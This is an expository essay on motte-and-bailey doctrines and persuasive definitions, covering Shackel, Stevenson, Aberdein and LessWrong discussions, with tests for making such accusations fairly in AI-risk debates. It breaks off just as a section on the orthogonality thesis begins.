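# Motte-and-bailey moves and persuasive definitions in AI risk debates

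## What motte-and-bailey moves and persuasive definitions are

In a motte-and-bailey move, a speaker makes a strong claim they cannot defend, retreats to a modest one when somebody objects, and returns to the strong claim once the objection has died down. In a persuasive definition, a speaker gives a word a new meaning and counts on people to keep feeling the approval or alarm they attached to the old one. Philosophers devised both ideas for disputes unrelated to computers, but people now accuse one another of both in debates about AI risk.

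Suppose a speaker at a public meeting says that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone within twenty years. A woman in the audience asks how he can be so sure. He answers that nobody can rule out disaster from a technology this powerful, and that surely she doesn't think the risk is zero. She doesn't, so she stops objecting. Ten minutes later he asks the meeting to support a worldwide ban, arguing that everyone will almost certainly die without one. She agreed only that the risk is above zero, but he uses her agreement to support a much stronger claim. A speaker on the other side can do the same by claiming that extinction by AI is a fantasy, switching under questioning to the claim that nobody has proved it will happen, and later returning to the original claim.

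### The castle and the truism

The name comes from a kind of medieval castle, and the philosopher Nicholas Shackel first applied it to arguments in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). In such a castle, a stone tower stands on a mound called the motte. The tower is dark and damp but very hard to capture, so people want it only for defence. Around it lies the bailey, the pleasant land where they want to live, protected by little more than a ditch. The ditch can hold off a few raiders. When a serious force arrives, the defenders retreat to the tower until the attackers lose patience and leave, then move back to the bailey.

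The bailey is the exciting claim that a speaker wants to make but can only weakly defend. The motte is the dull, safe claim to which the speaker retreats. A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims that survives because its defenders move between the two. Shackel's target was postmodernism, by which he meant a range of writers who hold that rationality is whatever people make it and so cannot bind anyone objectively. He wrote as a polemicist and openly offered his labels as a "vocabulary of dismissal", which is worth remembering when others use them in their own disputes.

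The shortest move he describes is the Troll's Truism, a single, mildly ambiguous sentence. One reading is trivially true, and the other is exciting but false and seems credible only because it is confused with the true one. "Morality is socially constructed" sounds like a radical relativism on which nothing is right or wrong beyond what a society decides. If "morality" means only people's beliefs about right and wrong, the sentence is true but trivial, since people obviously pick up many of their beliefs from one another.

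Shackel found a retreat of this kind in the Sokal affair. The physicist Alan Sokal had published a parody of postmodernist writing that denied, among other things, that there is an external world with properties independent of humanity. The literary theorist Stanley Fish replied that sociologists of science think the world is perfectly real, and that only people's accounts of it are human products. The reply alone proves little, because Fish can have retreated only if he or his allies had first occupied the bailey. Shackel has better evidence in the title of Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality*, since they explain early in the book that they meant the social construction of belief.

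A speaker who has no useful ambiguity to exploit can create one by redefining a word. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty announces that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument". He is free to define the word that way, but not to carry on as though he were still talking about glory. Shackel therefore calls arbitrary redefinition "Humpty Dumptying", and his main example is the French philosopher Michel Foucault.

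### "Truth" with its definition put back

In *Truth and Power*, Foucault writes that truth "is already power", that nobody can emancipate it from every system of power, and that the political question "is truth itself". If "truth" has its ordinary sense, these claims are startling, because they seem to imply that whether the earth goes round the sun depends on who is in power. But Foucault asks readers to understand truth as "a system of ordered procedures" for producing, regulating, circulating and using statements.

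Shackel replaces the word "truth" with the definition wherever it occurs. "Truth is already power" becomes the claim that procedures for producing and circulating statements are already power. Universities, ministries and newspapers all have such procedures, and the people who run them do have power. The remark about emancipation becomes the claim that nobody can free these procedures from every system of power, which few people ever hoped to do. The political question becomes how institutions produce statements, which is a reasonable topic for sociology. After the substitution, the claims are all true, or at least plausible, but no longer dramatic.

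A defender might answer that Foucault is proposing a theory of what truth is, not redefining the word. On this theory, a statement is true if and only if a society has manufactured it by its procedures. Shackel replies using the logician Alfred Tarski's condition that any theory of truth must imply every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Shackel then applies the theory, with this condition added, to a society of two thousand years ago.

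1. Society has manufactured the belief that the sun revolves around the earth.
2. By the theory, "the sun revolves around the earth" is therefore true.
3. By Tarski's condition, the sun therefore revolves around the earth.

The same steps would establish any falsehood that a society managed to manufacture. One might object that Tarski's condition tacitly assumes that truth is correspondence with reality, which Foucault's defenders reject. Shackel answers that the condition only records which sentences people call true, and that even minimalist theories of truth, which don't rely on correspondence, satisfy it.

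On Shackel's account, Foucault's sentences are correct but dull if he is redefining "truth", and exciting but false if he is offering a theory of it. A writer can exploit both readings by saying, when challenged, that he was using "truth" in his own sense, and afterwards going back to writing as if he had discovered something about truth. Shackel counts fourteen references to truth in one short passage, some using the word itself and others a stand-in such as "it" or "the mechanisms". He judges that eight fit only the redefined sense, three fit only the ordinary sense, and three are ambiguous.

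That sorting is Shackel's own, and it is the most disputable part of the case. Foucault says in the same text that by truth he does not mean "the ensemble of truths which are to be discovered and accepted". Shackel treats this remark as a careless slip that exposes the tactic, but a more sympathetic reader could take it as open notice that Foucault is using the word in a special sense. The charge holds only if Foucault or his followers then draw conclusions that depend on the ordinary sense of "truth".

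A redefinition can also do harm without any retreat to a more defensible claim. The sociologist David Bloor, whom Shackel also criticizes, defines knowledge as those beliefs that people confidently hold, live by and collectively endorse. This definition reduces an important question, whether a society's ways of producing beliefs give it knowledge, to whether the beliefs its people collectively endorse are collectively endorsed.

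### A doctrine, and the fallacies it makes possible

By 2014 bloggers had taken up the term, and many called the motte-and-bailey a "fallacy" or treated it as a kind of strategic equivocation. Shackel corrected them in a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog. He argued that a fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions and so not an argument at all. Equivocation means changing a term's meaning where it should stay fixed, and a speaker can usually move from the bailey to the motte without doing that. Shackel took part of the blame for the confusion, because he had presented Troll's Truisms, which do rest on equivocation, as the simplest case.

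The blogger Scott Alexander, who did much to spread the term, gives a good example of a retreat without equivocation in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*. A seller of quack medicine tells patients that his treatment cures cancer. Faced with evidence that it doesn't, he says that people need hope, and that even a placebo can relieve stress. Once the critic leaves, he goes back to promising cures. "Cures cancer" and "relieves stress" each keep the same meaning throughout, but the seller passes off a defence of the second claim as a defence of the first. Alexander thinks this works because people tend to argue about a vague cloud of ideas ("is quackery okay?") when they should argue about a specific proposition.

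Compare a real equivocation, from Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*:

1. Bats are mammals.
2. Bats have handles.
3. So some mammals have handles.

"Bats" is the middle term, which appears in both premises and can join them only if it means the same thing in each. Here the first premise needs the animal and the second needs the sporting equipment. Stoneham adds that the argument becomes valid if either meaning is used throughout, but the speaker then lacks a reason to believe one of the premises. In harder cases, nobody can see this just by reading the argument. One example is the argument that equality between all people is impossible because individuals differ, that socialism presupposes such equality, and that socialism is therefore mistaken. "Equality" might mean sameness of outcome or equal treatment. Whether the argument equivocates depends on whether its author has reasons for both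 premises under one of those meanings, and the way to find out is to ask for them.

An equivocation of this sort can be written out in three lines, and a critic can point to the word whose meaning changed. A motte-and-bailey doctrine can be seen only over time, by comparing what people assert when unchallenged with what they assert when challenged. Often different people make the two assertions, which raises the question of whether a whole group can answer for the pattern. Fallacies occur when somebody uses the doctrine to argue. The basic one, Shackel writes in Practical Ethics, is to offer the arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey. Its crudest form is "motte, therefore bailey", as in "the patients feel calmer, so the treatment works on cancer".

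Shackel goes too far when he calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. Showing that someone has defended the wrong claim establishes only that the bailey has not been defended so far, and it may still be true. A critic can also seem to be making this diagnosis while doing what Alexander calls weak-manning, which is picking the silliest thing any real person on the other side has said and treating it as the position everyone there secretly holds.

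### Stevenson on the prize in a word

Foucault states his definition openly, yet the sentences around it still sound dramatic. Shackel explains this by saying that writers prepare readers to accept the new meaning by presenting it as the deeper content of the old concept. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson had given a fuller explanation in 1938, in an essay on persuasive definitions that he later reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963).

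Stevenson distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, its power to convey beliefs about a thing, from its emotive meaning, its power to express or stir up attitudes for or against the thing. Most words have both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains these powers using Stevenson's own comparison to coffee, which has a steady power to stimulate even though its effect on a drinker depends on how tired he is and what is in his stomach. A word's emotive meaning is a similarly steady power, built up through long use, and it can outlast whatever first gave rise to it.

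In a persuasive definition, the speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leaves its emotive meaning largely unchanged, and so tries, knowingly or not, to redirect what people care about. Stevenson's main example is an imaginary community in which "cultured" at first means only widely read and acquainted with the arts. People come to admire those qualities and say the word with awe or careful modesty, until the word itself evokes admiration. They then start using it as a loose compliment for anyone who has some of the qualities, and its descriptive meaning blurs. Eventually a man who cares little for reading and a great deal for imaginative sensitivity argues that being well read has nothing to do with culture, because the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity.

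Nobody had used the word in quite that sense before, so he is not reporting usage, nor is he introducing an abbreviation. Stevenson calls such words "prizes" that speakers try to award to the qualities they favour. This man takes the prize from the readers and museum-goers and gives it to the sensitive, without arguing for either step. The word's blurred meaning helped him, because people notice the switch when a word has a firm meaning. When Spinoza gave the name "God" to the single substance of which he thought everything consists, the orthodox called him an atheist.

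The words "true" and "real" often signal a persuasive definition. Stevenson quotes a character in Aldous Huxley's novel *Eyeless in Gaza* who mocks the brewers' trade papers for their articles on "true temperance". Ordinary temperance means refusing to drink, whereas true temperance allows a bottle of claret at every meal and then "three double whiskies after dinner". A speaker can also redefine a word without announcing a definition. Nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet", which was true in their own very narrow sense of "poet". Stevenson grants that they had noticed a real difference between Pope and Shakespeare or Milton, and that the narrow sense drew attention to it. But it also denied Pope an honour, which noticing the difference would not have done by itself.

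Stevenson calls a definition persuasive when the word has a strong emotive meaning and the speaker is using it mainly to sway people. A scientist who coins a technical term shows an interest in whatever it names and may pass that interest on, but this alone doesn't make the definition persuasive. Nor is a definition persuasive if the speaker would happily accept any other word that preserved the distinction.

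People can keep disputing such words after they agree on the facts. Stevenson imagines two men who disagree about whether a law is just. One calls a law just if it leads to results A and B, the other if it leads to B and C. They investigate and agree that the law leads to A and B but not C. Each can now say something true in his own sense of "just", but they keep quarrelling because one is for the law and the other is against it. More facts may help indirectly, since the second man may drop C from his definition if he learns that it has consequences he dislikes. But he may also learn everything about the law and still not change his mind.

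In a later version of the culture example, two people discuss a friend. The first says the friend lacks culture, pointing to his poor education and limited literary references. The second replies that the friend has culture in the true sense because he is so imaginative and original. Stevenson finds a persuasive definition only in the reply. ICAR's *Persuasive Definition*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, objects that the first speaker also uses a definition, the traditional one, to exclude the friend. That is right, since a definition's age does not make it neutral. But only the second speaker changes what the word describes, and Stevenson's term refers to that change.

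The opposite move keeps a word's descriptive meaning and changes the feeling attached to it. The champion of sensitivity could have let "culture" go on meaning reading and the arts, and said instead, "Culture is only fool's gold; the true metal is imaginative sensitivity." Stevenson later called this a persuasive quasi-definition. It can make the feeling attached to a word either less or more favourable. Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, mention "blackguard", an insult that a speaker can turn into praise while still applying it to the same men.

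### Sense and tone

Stevenson tied this account to emotivism, the ethical theory that people use a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" chiefly to express an attitude and to invite others to share it. The theory has well-known difficulties. A person who says "if insulting others is wrong, I'll stop" may not be expressing disapproval, yet "wrong" must mean the same thing there as it does elsewhere. Macagno and Walton add that if emotive meaning is an effect on the hearer, a word will have different meanings for different hearers.

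Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, restates the idea of a persuasive definition using the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's sense and its tone. Tone is the favourable or unfavourable colouring that makes no difference to whether a sentence is true. Lepore and Stone use Frege's example of "dog" and "cur". If it is true that a dog howled all night, it is also true that a cur did, though only "cur" is derogatory. For Aberdein, a persuasive definition is any argument meant to gain an advantage by changing a term's sense or reference (the things it applies to) while keeping its tone. People can accept this account whether or not they believe in objective moral facts. It also extends the idea beyond ethics to any subject in which a word's tone can sway an argument.

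Pruś and Aberdein (2022), in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*, give examples of a persuasive definition and a quasi-definition. In the first, someone defines "racism" as any unequal treatment on the basis of ethnicity, then calls a voter racist for supporting an electoral law that gives ethnic minorities special privileges. This is a persuasive definition because the word now covers more but is still just as damning. In the second, someone defines "cowardice" as a reasonable act of protecting oneself or one's family. This is a quasi-definition because it tries to remove the disgrace from the same behaviour, though "reasonable" also adds to the description. Aberdein uses the term "degenerate definition" for cases in which sense, reference and tone all change together.

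### Where the two ideas meet

Macagno and Walton explain the force of a persuasive definition by the arguments folded up inside it. One classifies a thing under the word, and another draws a verdict from the values that people attach to the word. Unfolded, the defence of the friend looks like this:

1. He is cultured.
2. Cultured people deserve admiration.
3. So he deserves admiration.

The speaker gets the first premise by redefining "cultured" as imaginative, but the audience grants the second because of what "cultured" used to mean. This is the same equivocation as in the bats example, but harder to notice. By Stoneham's standard, the speaker can clear himself by defending the second premise in the new sense, arguing that imaginative people deserve admiration as such, though he would then hardly need the word "cultured".

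A persuasive definition can supply the motte in a motte-and-bailey move. Suppose a brewer advertises that his best customers are temperate men, hoping the public will give them the respect it gives to sobriety. A doctor objects that they are drunk every evening. The brewer replies that by temperance he means true temperance, a fixed ration of claret and whisky, and that his customers never exceed it. This is his motte, and it can't be refuted because the definition makes it true. Once the doctor has left, the next advertisement says "temperate" again without the explanation. The brewer returns to this bailey because the word still has its old approving tone. Shackel's crossing-out deflates the claim by replacing the word with its stated sense, which removes the tone, since nobody respects a man for drinking a bottle of claret with each meal.

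Motte-and-bailey moves and persuasive definitions can occur separately. The seller of quack cures makes a motte-and-bailey move without redefining any word. A speaker can also redefine a word openly and keep to the new meaning throughout, perhaps doing nothing wrong. For example, Aberdein cites a definition attributed to Gandhi, on which a victory must leave the defeated without hatred for the victor.

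### The two camps

In the debate over AI risk, the worried camp believes that advanced AI carries a serious risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The sceptical camp believes that this risk is negligible, unsupported or a poor guide to policy. Both camps are loose groupings whose members disagree about a good deal, and many people belong to neither.

The accusations between them go back at least to 2014, when Alexander included an AI example in his list of motte-and-bailey doctrines. Some forecasters said that a "singularity" was certain to come. When asked to justify that certainty, they defined the word as a time when technology is so different that nobody today can imagine it, and few people would dispute that such a time will come. The rest of the time they used the word to mean an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario in which machines rapidly improve their own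 intelligence. Alexander wrote that this scenario is far less certain and that a forecaster would need a lot more evidence before predicting it.

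## When the accusation is fair

Alexander's complaint about the singularity doesn't name or quote any forecasters. To check it, a reader would have to find someone who predicted an intelligence explosion with certainty, defended the prediction as a truism about strange technology, and then went back to predicting the explosion. Such people may well have existed in 2014. But it is easy to make the accusation without finding one, and writers on the subject disagree about how much of this evidence an accuser should provide.

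### A safe core with guesses around it

Shackel sets a fairly low bar for the accusation. In his original paper, he writes that an entire theory may be a motte-and-bailey doctrine "just by virtue of" having a core of defensible but dull claims surrounded by exciting claims that its holders can only lightly defend. He calls the diagnosis fatal because anyone familiar with the doctrine will then see that it survived only because its defenders moved back and forth between the two kinds of claim.

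The accusation makes most sense against a theory with a long public history. Shackel thought that critics had repeatedly refuted postmodernist claims, and that postmodernists returned to the same claims each time the refutation was out of sight. They might have looked reasonable in any single exchange, but someone who has watched many exchanges can see the pattern, and it would be odd to forbid them to mention it.

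But theories held in good faith also normally combine well-supported claims with more speculative ones. Suppose a cardiologist knows from a trial that a new drug lowers blood pressure, and suspects that it also prevents strokes. She cares about the claim about strokes, but she can defend the claim about blood pressure much better. Medicine needs guesses like hers to make progress, and she has done nothing wrong by believing both claims, as long as she is more confident of the one about blood pressure.

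Suppose a colleague challenges her claim that the drug prevents strokes. She might retreat for good, admitting that she can't show it and claiming only that the drug lowers blood pressure. Or she might run a trial that counts strokes and return to her old claim with results that support it. She makes a motte-and-bailey move only if she answers the challenge with her blood-pressure data, waits for the colleague to leave, and tells the next patient that the drug prevents strokes. She starts with the same two beliefs in all three cases, so a critic can find the fault only by looking at how she handles challenges.

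How well a claim can be defended also depends on who is defending it. A family doctor who heard about the drug at a conference may only be able to support the stroke claim by saying that high blood pressure is bad for people, whereas the cardiologist could cite studies. His retreat shows that he can't defend the claim, but the cardiologist may still be able to. A critic who argues only with people like him will take every retreat as proof that the claim has no defence.

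### Why a moderate cannot clear herself

Some people think the accusation does harm even when the pattern behind it is real. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, states this view well. Its author agrees that people make the move but can't remember any discussion that the term improved.

The post begins with an invented conversation based on several real, frustrating ones. A critic says that LessWrong's kind of rationality means basing all one's thinking on explicit calculation. The author points to articles in which members of the forum also recommend using emotion and intuition. The critic replies that those articles are just the motte, and that in practice the members recommend calculating everything. Citing more articles won't help, because the critic will dismiss each one as part of the motte.

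The author then describes a harder case with three groups. Group A always makes a sensible claim, and group B always makes a wild one. Group C makes the wild claim and falls back on the sensible one whenever somebody objects. Suppose Anna belongs to group A, and an outsider accuses "her group" of a motte-and-bailey move.

Anna can show that she has made only the sensible claim for years. But people in group C have also made it many times, whenever they were challenged. If a sincere moderate and a disguised radical are equally likely to make the sensible claim when challenged, hearing it doesn't help the outsider tell which one he is talking to. He can also link to examples of people who seem to be Anna's allies retreating from the wild claim to the sensible one, and he is right about those people.

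She might answer that those people belong to group C and she belongs to group A. But in practice all three groups usually go by a single name, and the moderates have no separate membership. Even a clear separation might not help her, because one group can make outrageous claims while another makes sensible claims that support them. The post gives the example of Finnish political parties, whose youth organisations often make more radical claims than the parties do. This may be partly deliberate and partly because young people are more radical. Nobody can say how much is deliberate, which makes it easier for a party to deny responsibility.

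So Anna has no evidence that the outsider would accept. That is unfair to her, but the author's warning is mainly for the outsider, who may have put himself in a position where he will never change his mind, even if he is wrong.

Readers of the post defended the concept. One argued that the accusation properly applies only to a single person who shifts between two claims, either in one work or across several works meant to be consistent. On this view, the real mistake is to hold everyone who goes by a name responsible for every opinion ever put forward under it. People make the same mistake when they accuse a movement of contradicting itself, and nobody blames the concept of inconsistency for that. Another reader suggested calling a charge against groups A or B a "straw-motte-and-bailey". The author accepted the description but pointed out that it doesn't help Anna, who still can't prove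 that groups A and B exist and that not everyone is secretly in group C.

Other readers thought Anna could do more than point to her record. When asked, she can admit that some of her allies say wild things, and she can decline to cover for them. One reader proposed inviting her to announce in the group's own channels that the wild claim is false. This avoids the earlier difficulty because a sincere moderate, who gives up little by making the announcement, is more likely to make it than a disguised radical, who would have to give up the claim he wants to advance. If Anna refuses and the next day shares an ally's post making the wild claim, the outsider has some reason to suspect her, and more if she benefits a great deal from her allies' extremism, as the good cop benefits from the bad cop.

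A refusal on its own proves little, though, because declining to denounce a claim is not the same as asserting it. As another reader remarked, if strangers could get answers from you by threatening your reputation, you would spend a lot of time answering them. Anna may be busy, or may dislike loyalty tests.

People who switch between two claims don't always know they are doing it. One reader of the post was reading *Consciousness Explained* and had accepted its argument that there is no "Cartesian theater", a place in the mind where experiences appear before an inner spectator. But the reader kept returning to the old picture, and found the moment of switching hard to notice. An accusation of "motte and bailey" at that moment would probably have made the reader defensive and prompted no second thoughts. An accuser can show that a switch occurred without showing that anyone intended it, and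 will usually do better not to allege intent.

### One doctrine, many speakers

Shackel answers the objection about different speakers by distinguishing a fallacy from a doctrine. Remarks by two people don't make up one argument, so nobody can fairly call them a fallacy, but many people can hold one doctrine. In his view, if they say they hold it, a critic may fault them for the way it survives, even if some of them assert only the motte and others only the bailey. Otherwise the enthusiasts could keep making wild claims indefinitely, protected by their respectable colleagues.

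The declaration matters because, unlike members of a church with a creed or a party with a manifesto, most people who argue on the same side of a question have not agreed to a common statement. *Mob and Bailey* (Screwtape, 2023) shows how easily an opponent can mistake such people for one shifty person. In its example, Amy asks Bob why he values tautologies, which convey no new information, and he answers mildly that they help him organise his thoughts. When she worries about people who use them to win arguments, he tells her to go soak her head. He soon concedes that lovers of tautology should be more careful, then complains about idiots who want to ban whatever they don't understand.

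In Screwtape's example, Bob seems to alternate between a modest view and a contemptuous one. Screwtape then reprints the conversation with the correct names, showing that the rude lines came from Bella, who had joined without Amy noticing. Bob and Bella had each been consistent throughout. Screwtape admits to having skimmed over names in fast-moving chats, where such mix-ups happen. People can make the same mistake even when they know they are addressing a crowd. If a dozen people like Bella pounce on every concession Amy makes to Bob, she will start to see Bob's modest view as a trick. Screwtape's remedy is to choose one person, ask what that person believes, and ignore everyone else until the conversation is over.

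One commenter objected that people sometimes need to address a group as a group. Screwtape also gives an example of this. A university official complains about the Tautology Club after its president spray-paints the club's slogan on a professor's chest, and Bob, the vice-president, responds by praising the members who behave well. The official is right to be unimpressed, since the president holds an office in the club. Screwtape agrees that people can find out who makes the decisions in an organised body such as an army and talk to them. In a political movement or a fandom, however, one member may never have heard of another.

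Shackel and the readers who insist on a single speaker can therefore both be right, because they are talking about different charges. A critic who accuses a person must show that the person made both claims. If the claims come from two speakers, the critic can only accuse a doctrine, and needs something that both speakers accept as stating their view, such as a creed, a joint statement or an organisation's official position. Neither the worried camp nor the sceptical camp has such a statement, so a critic who quotes one worried researcher's cautious paper and another's alarming interview has shown only that the two researchers disagree.

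It is still easy to see why outsiders feel they are dealing with one doctrine. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* (Raemon, 2025) discusses the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose central claim is that if anybody builds superintelligent AI using anything like present methods, everyone on earth will die. Some people worry that if they agree with that claim, others will treat them as having agreed to much more. Raemon thinks the worry is reasonable. The people at MIRI, the institute behind the book, choose their words carefully at their best, but many other people who fear AI are hardly careful at all.

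Raemon describes a similar problem in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Its leaders may sincerely tell members not to exhaust themselves. But while a movement is growing, most of its members are fairly new and have not absorbed that advice, and outsiders mostly hear from them. Without anyone planning it, outsiders hear a strong claim from the crowd and a moderate one from the leaders.

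Raemon's main suggestion is that anyone who asks people to agree to a simple statement should also tell them what larger conclusion it is meant to support. According to Raemon, MIRI has mostly done this, for instance by saying openly that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. People may find that conclusion appalling, but they can see it before they agree to the simple statement.

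One commenter was less strict and thought "some mild motte-and-bailey" might be part of the wisest strategy available. A television programme could report that many people whom viewers like oppose building superintelligence, then immediately warn that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone. The commenter would not use airtime to explain that some of those people don't share the warning, but thought it would be a mistake to say falsely that they do. This standard is too lenient, because the programme is arranged so that viewers will wrongly conclude that those people share the warning.

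### When the critic supplies the bailey

An accuser can also get the bailey wrong by attributing to people a strong claim that they neither made nor need. Effective altruists say that this happens to them. They ask people to make doing good efficiently and impartially one of the projects of their lives, for example by choosing charities that achieve more with each donation. Few people argue against this, though few do it. Some critics respond by attacking utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. When an effective altruist replies that she was asking for something much more modest, they accuse her of retreating to a motte. But if she was making the modest request all along, she hasn't retreated, and the critics have mistaken what she wants for a fallback from a claim she never made.

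Two questions help to tell this mistake from a motte-and-bailey move. The first is whether the proponent would be satisfied if you accepted the modest claim and acted on it. Nobody wants to live in the tower of Shackel's castle, so a proponent who is content with the modest claim is probably not using it as a refuge. The second is whether the proponent's other commitments require the strong claim. Someone who asks donors to choose effective charities may also be a utilitarian, and be glad to defend utilitarianism when that is the subject. But her request doesn't depend on utilitarianism, because donors can choose effective charities without being impartial between their own children and everyone else's.

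One charge on Alexander's list in Slate Star Codex may be fair. Critics of the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and related blogs, complain that it defines rationality as whatever helps you achieve your goals. Once you agree that more rationality is good, its members tell you that you have agreed to learn Bayesian statistics. If the critics are reporting this accurately, agreement with the modest claim did not satisfy the rationalists for long. You can judge whether people are content with a modest claim better by what they ask for next than by their assurances, since anyone can say they are content.

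Alexander regards weak-manning, or picking on the silliest people on the other side, as the mirror image of a motte-and-bailey move. Weak-manning replaces a strong position with a weak one that is easier to attack, while a motte-and-bailey move replaces a weak position with a strong one that is easier to defend. Two people who know both terms can therefore accuse each other indefinitely. If you defend feminism by saying that women are people, and I attack it by denying that all men are terrible, I can accuse you of choosing the safest claim available and you can accuse me of choosing the stupidest. Both accusations are correct, but neither of us has said anything useful about feminism.

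Alexander advises giving up the word and stating the particular proposition in dispute. He thinks that if it is hard to tell which side is cheating, the discussion went wrong some time ago and the two sides probably don't know what they are arguing about. A commenter on Raemon's post similarly suggested writing down the central claim so that everybody can see if it changes. This works well for two people with a bounded question. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* points out that it doesn't always work for groups, and cites Alexander's admission elsewhere that he can't simply opt out of being a liberal. If other people regard him as one, whatever discredits liberals will discredit him, so he sometimes has to defend a label he would prefer to drop.

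Shackel met a version of the weak-man complaint before his paper appeared in its final form, when he presented some of the material at a conference in 2003 and Randy Harris replied. In *Commentary on Shackel*, Harris (2003) called him "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight" as the postmodernists, because while they withdrew to their towers, he kept withdrawing to his siege engine. *The Motte and Bailey Fallacy*, a discussion on a philosophy forum, includes the remark and takes it to mean that the accuser may be at fault for failing to read an opponent charitably. Harris has a point, because a critic who can dismiss a whole doctrine with a label no longer has to examine its claims.

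### When a redefinition is legitimate

The charge of persuasive definition needs limits too, since scientists and lawyers redefine words all the time. Burgess-Jackson proposed such limits in *Rape and Persuasive Definition* (1995), during a bitter dispute. Critics had accused radical feminists of stretching "rape" to cover acts that nobody had previously called rape, while keeping the word's full power to horrify. One disputed definition, by the feminist Robin Morgan, counted any intercourse that the woman had not initiated out of her own genuine affection and desire. Liberal feminists defined rape by the absence of informed, rational consent.

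Burgess-Jackson's criterion starts from the vagueness of most emotionally charged words. A vague word clearly applies to some cases, clearly doesn't apply to others, and leaves the rest undecided. The word "child", for example, covers a six-year-old and doesn't cover a forty-year-old, but it's unclear whether it covers a sixteen-year-old. A redefinition that reclassifies a clear case is illegitimate, at least if deception is bad. One that only settles undecided cases is legitimate if an independent theory supports it. A charity could therefore count everyone under eighteen as a child if it had a good reason for drawing the line there, but it couldn't count forty-year-olds. Burgess-Jackson cites "negligence" in law and "energy" in physics as vague words that specialists took from ordinary speech and made more precise. If a word isn't vague, it has no undecided cases to settle, so any persuasive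 redefinition of it is illegitimate.

He also noticed that the accusation can itself involve a persuasive definition. On his account only some persuasive definitions are objectionable, but the phrase "persuasive definition" has a negative connotation. People who apply it to every redefinition they dislike, including harmless ones, are giving a persuasive definition of "persuasive definition", because they extend what the phrase covers while keeping its negative connotation.

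Aberdein objects that the criterion is circular, because the speaker's own theory can create the doubt that the redefinition then settles. For example, a politician might hold that adults become children when they live on public money. By arguing for this theory, he creates a dispute over whether a forty-year-old on benefits is a child. He can then say that he is only settling a disputed case and has a theory to support his decision. Almost any redefinition would meet the criterion, provided that someone had invented a theory for it.

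Aberdein considers two repairs. We could require that people were already in doubt about the case before the redefinition. If this means only before the speaker first used the new definition, he can satisfy it by publishing his theory first. If it means before anybody had thought of the theory, we would have to research the history of ideas to judge a remark made in a debate. Alternatively, we could require that people would have been in doubt even without the theory, but then we would have to guess what they would have thought if nobody had proposed it.

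Both repairs also give the wrong answer about Gandhi's definition of victory, which requires that the loser not be left hating the winner. "Victory" was not obviously ambiguous before Gandhi spoke, so every version of the criterion except perhaps the weakest would condemn a remark that seems acceptable. Aberdein thinks it is acceptable because a listener can see that Gandhi is saying something new and can guess how he would argue for it.

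Aberdein's own rule therefore concerns the exchange between speaker and listener. Someone who uses a persuasive definition invites others to accept his theory's definitions without argument, at least for the moment. He may do so only if he makes clear that the definition comes from his theory and justifies the change. The listener need not agree with the new definition, but must be able to recognise that the word has been redefined and see why. The speaker must also have a reason for giving an old word a new sense instead of coining a new word. How much defence the definition needs depends on how he uses it. An aphorism that draws attention to something may need hardly any, whereas an argument that fails without the definition needs a good deal. Aberdein excuses "pro-choice" and "pro-life" as efficient public relations, because neither slogan is likely to mislead anyone about what its users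 want.

A speaker who redefines a word may be accused of changing the subject. When followers of Copernicus defined a planet as a body that orbits the sun, followers of Ptolemy, who had defined it as a body that moves around the earth, could have objected that these were no longer planets. The Copernicans could point at the planets in reply, since both sides were trying to describe the same lights in the sky. Nobody can point at justice or intelligence in that way. For abstract words, Aberdein relies on a core meaning that the new definition must preserve, but he admits that it may be impossible to state one precisely, so his rule is least definite for the words people argue about most.

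Aberdein applies it to the feminist definition and separates two accusations that critics tend to treat as one. The definition is sometimes illegitimate, because radical feminists can certainly use it in ways that mislead listeners about which acts they mean, and can benefit from the confusion. To show that it is always illegitimate, a critic would have to show that radical feminists are unable or unwilling to defend it. Aberdein doubts that anyone could show this, and concludes that radical feminists may use the definition if they take enough care.

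The same distinction applies when a technical report defines a word in its opening pages. An expert who reads the report has been told the definition, but someone who sees only a headline containing the word has not. A writer who knows this and relies on the word's ordinary sense in the headline is misleading that reader, even if the report was careful.

### Tests for an accusation

To prove a motte-and-bailey move, an accuser should be able to show the first five of these things. The sixth applies to a charge of persuasive definition.

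1. The same person made both claims, or the people who made them have declared their adherence to one doctrine.
2. Both claims are on record, in words that the speakers meant literally.
3. The speaker fell back on the modest claim when challenged, and took up the strong one again afterwards.
4. The modest claim would not satisfy the speaker, or would not support what the speaker is asking for.
5. The speaker gave no separate argument for the strong claim before returning to it.
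6. The speaker gave a charged word a new sense and relied on its old tone, without telling the audience about the change or without defending it.

The accusation against the man who told a public meeting that AI would almost certainly kill everyone within twenty years passes the first five tests. He made both the strong claim and the weak one himself within ten minutes, and he needed the strong one to justify the worldwide ban he wanted. Alexander's singularity forecasters may have behaved just as badly, but without a name or a quotation, the charge against them fails the second test. Proving the charge doesn't settle whether the strong claim is true, so the man at the meeting might still be right about AI, even though he gave his audience no reason to think so.

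## The orthogonality thesis: from possible to likely

Some critics make a similar complaint about the orthogonality thesis, and they can point to published sentences, whereas Alexander's singularity forecasters left nothing to quote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The critics say that members of the worried camp defend the thesis as a claim about which machines are possible, then use it as a claim about which machines are likely.

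### What Bostrom was arguing against

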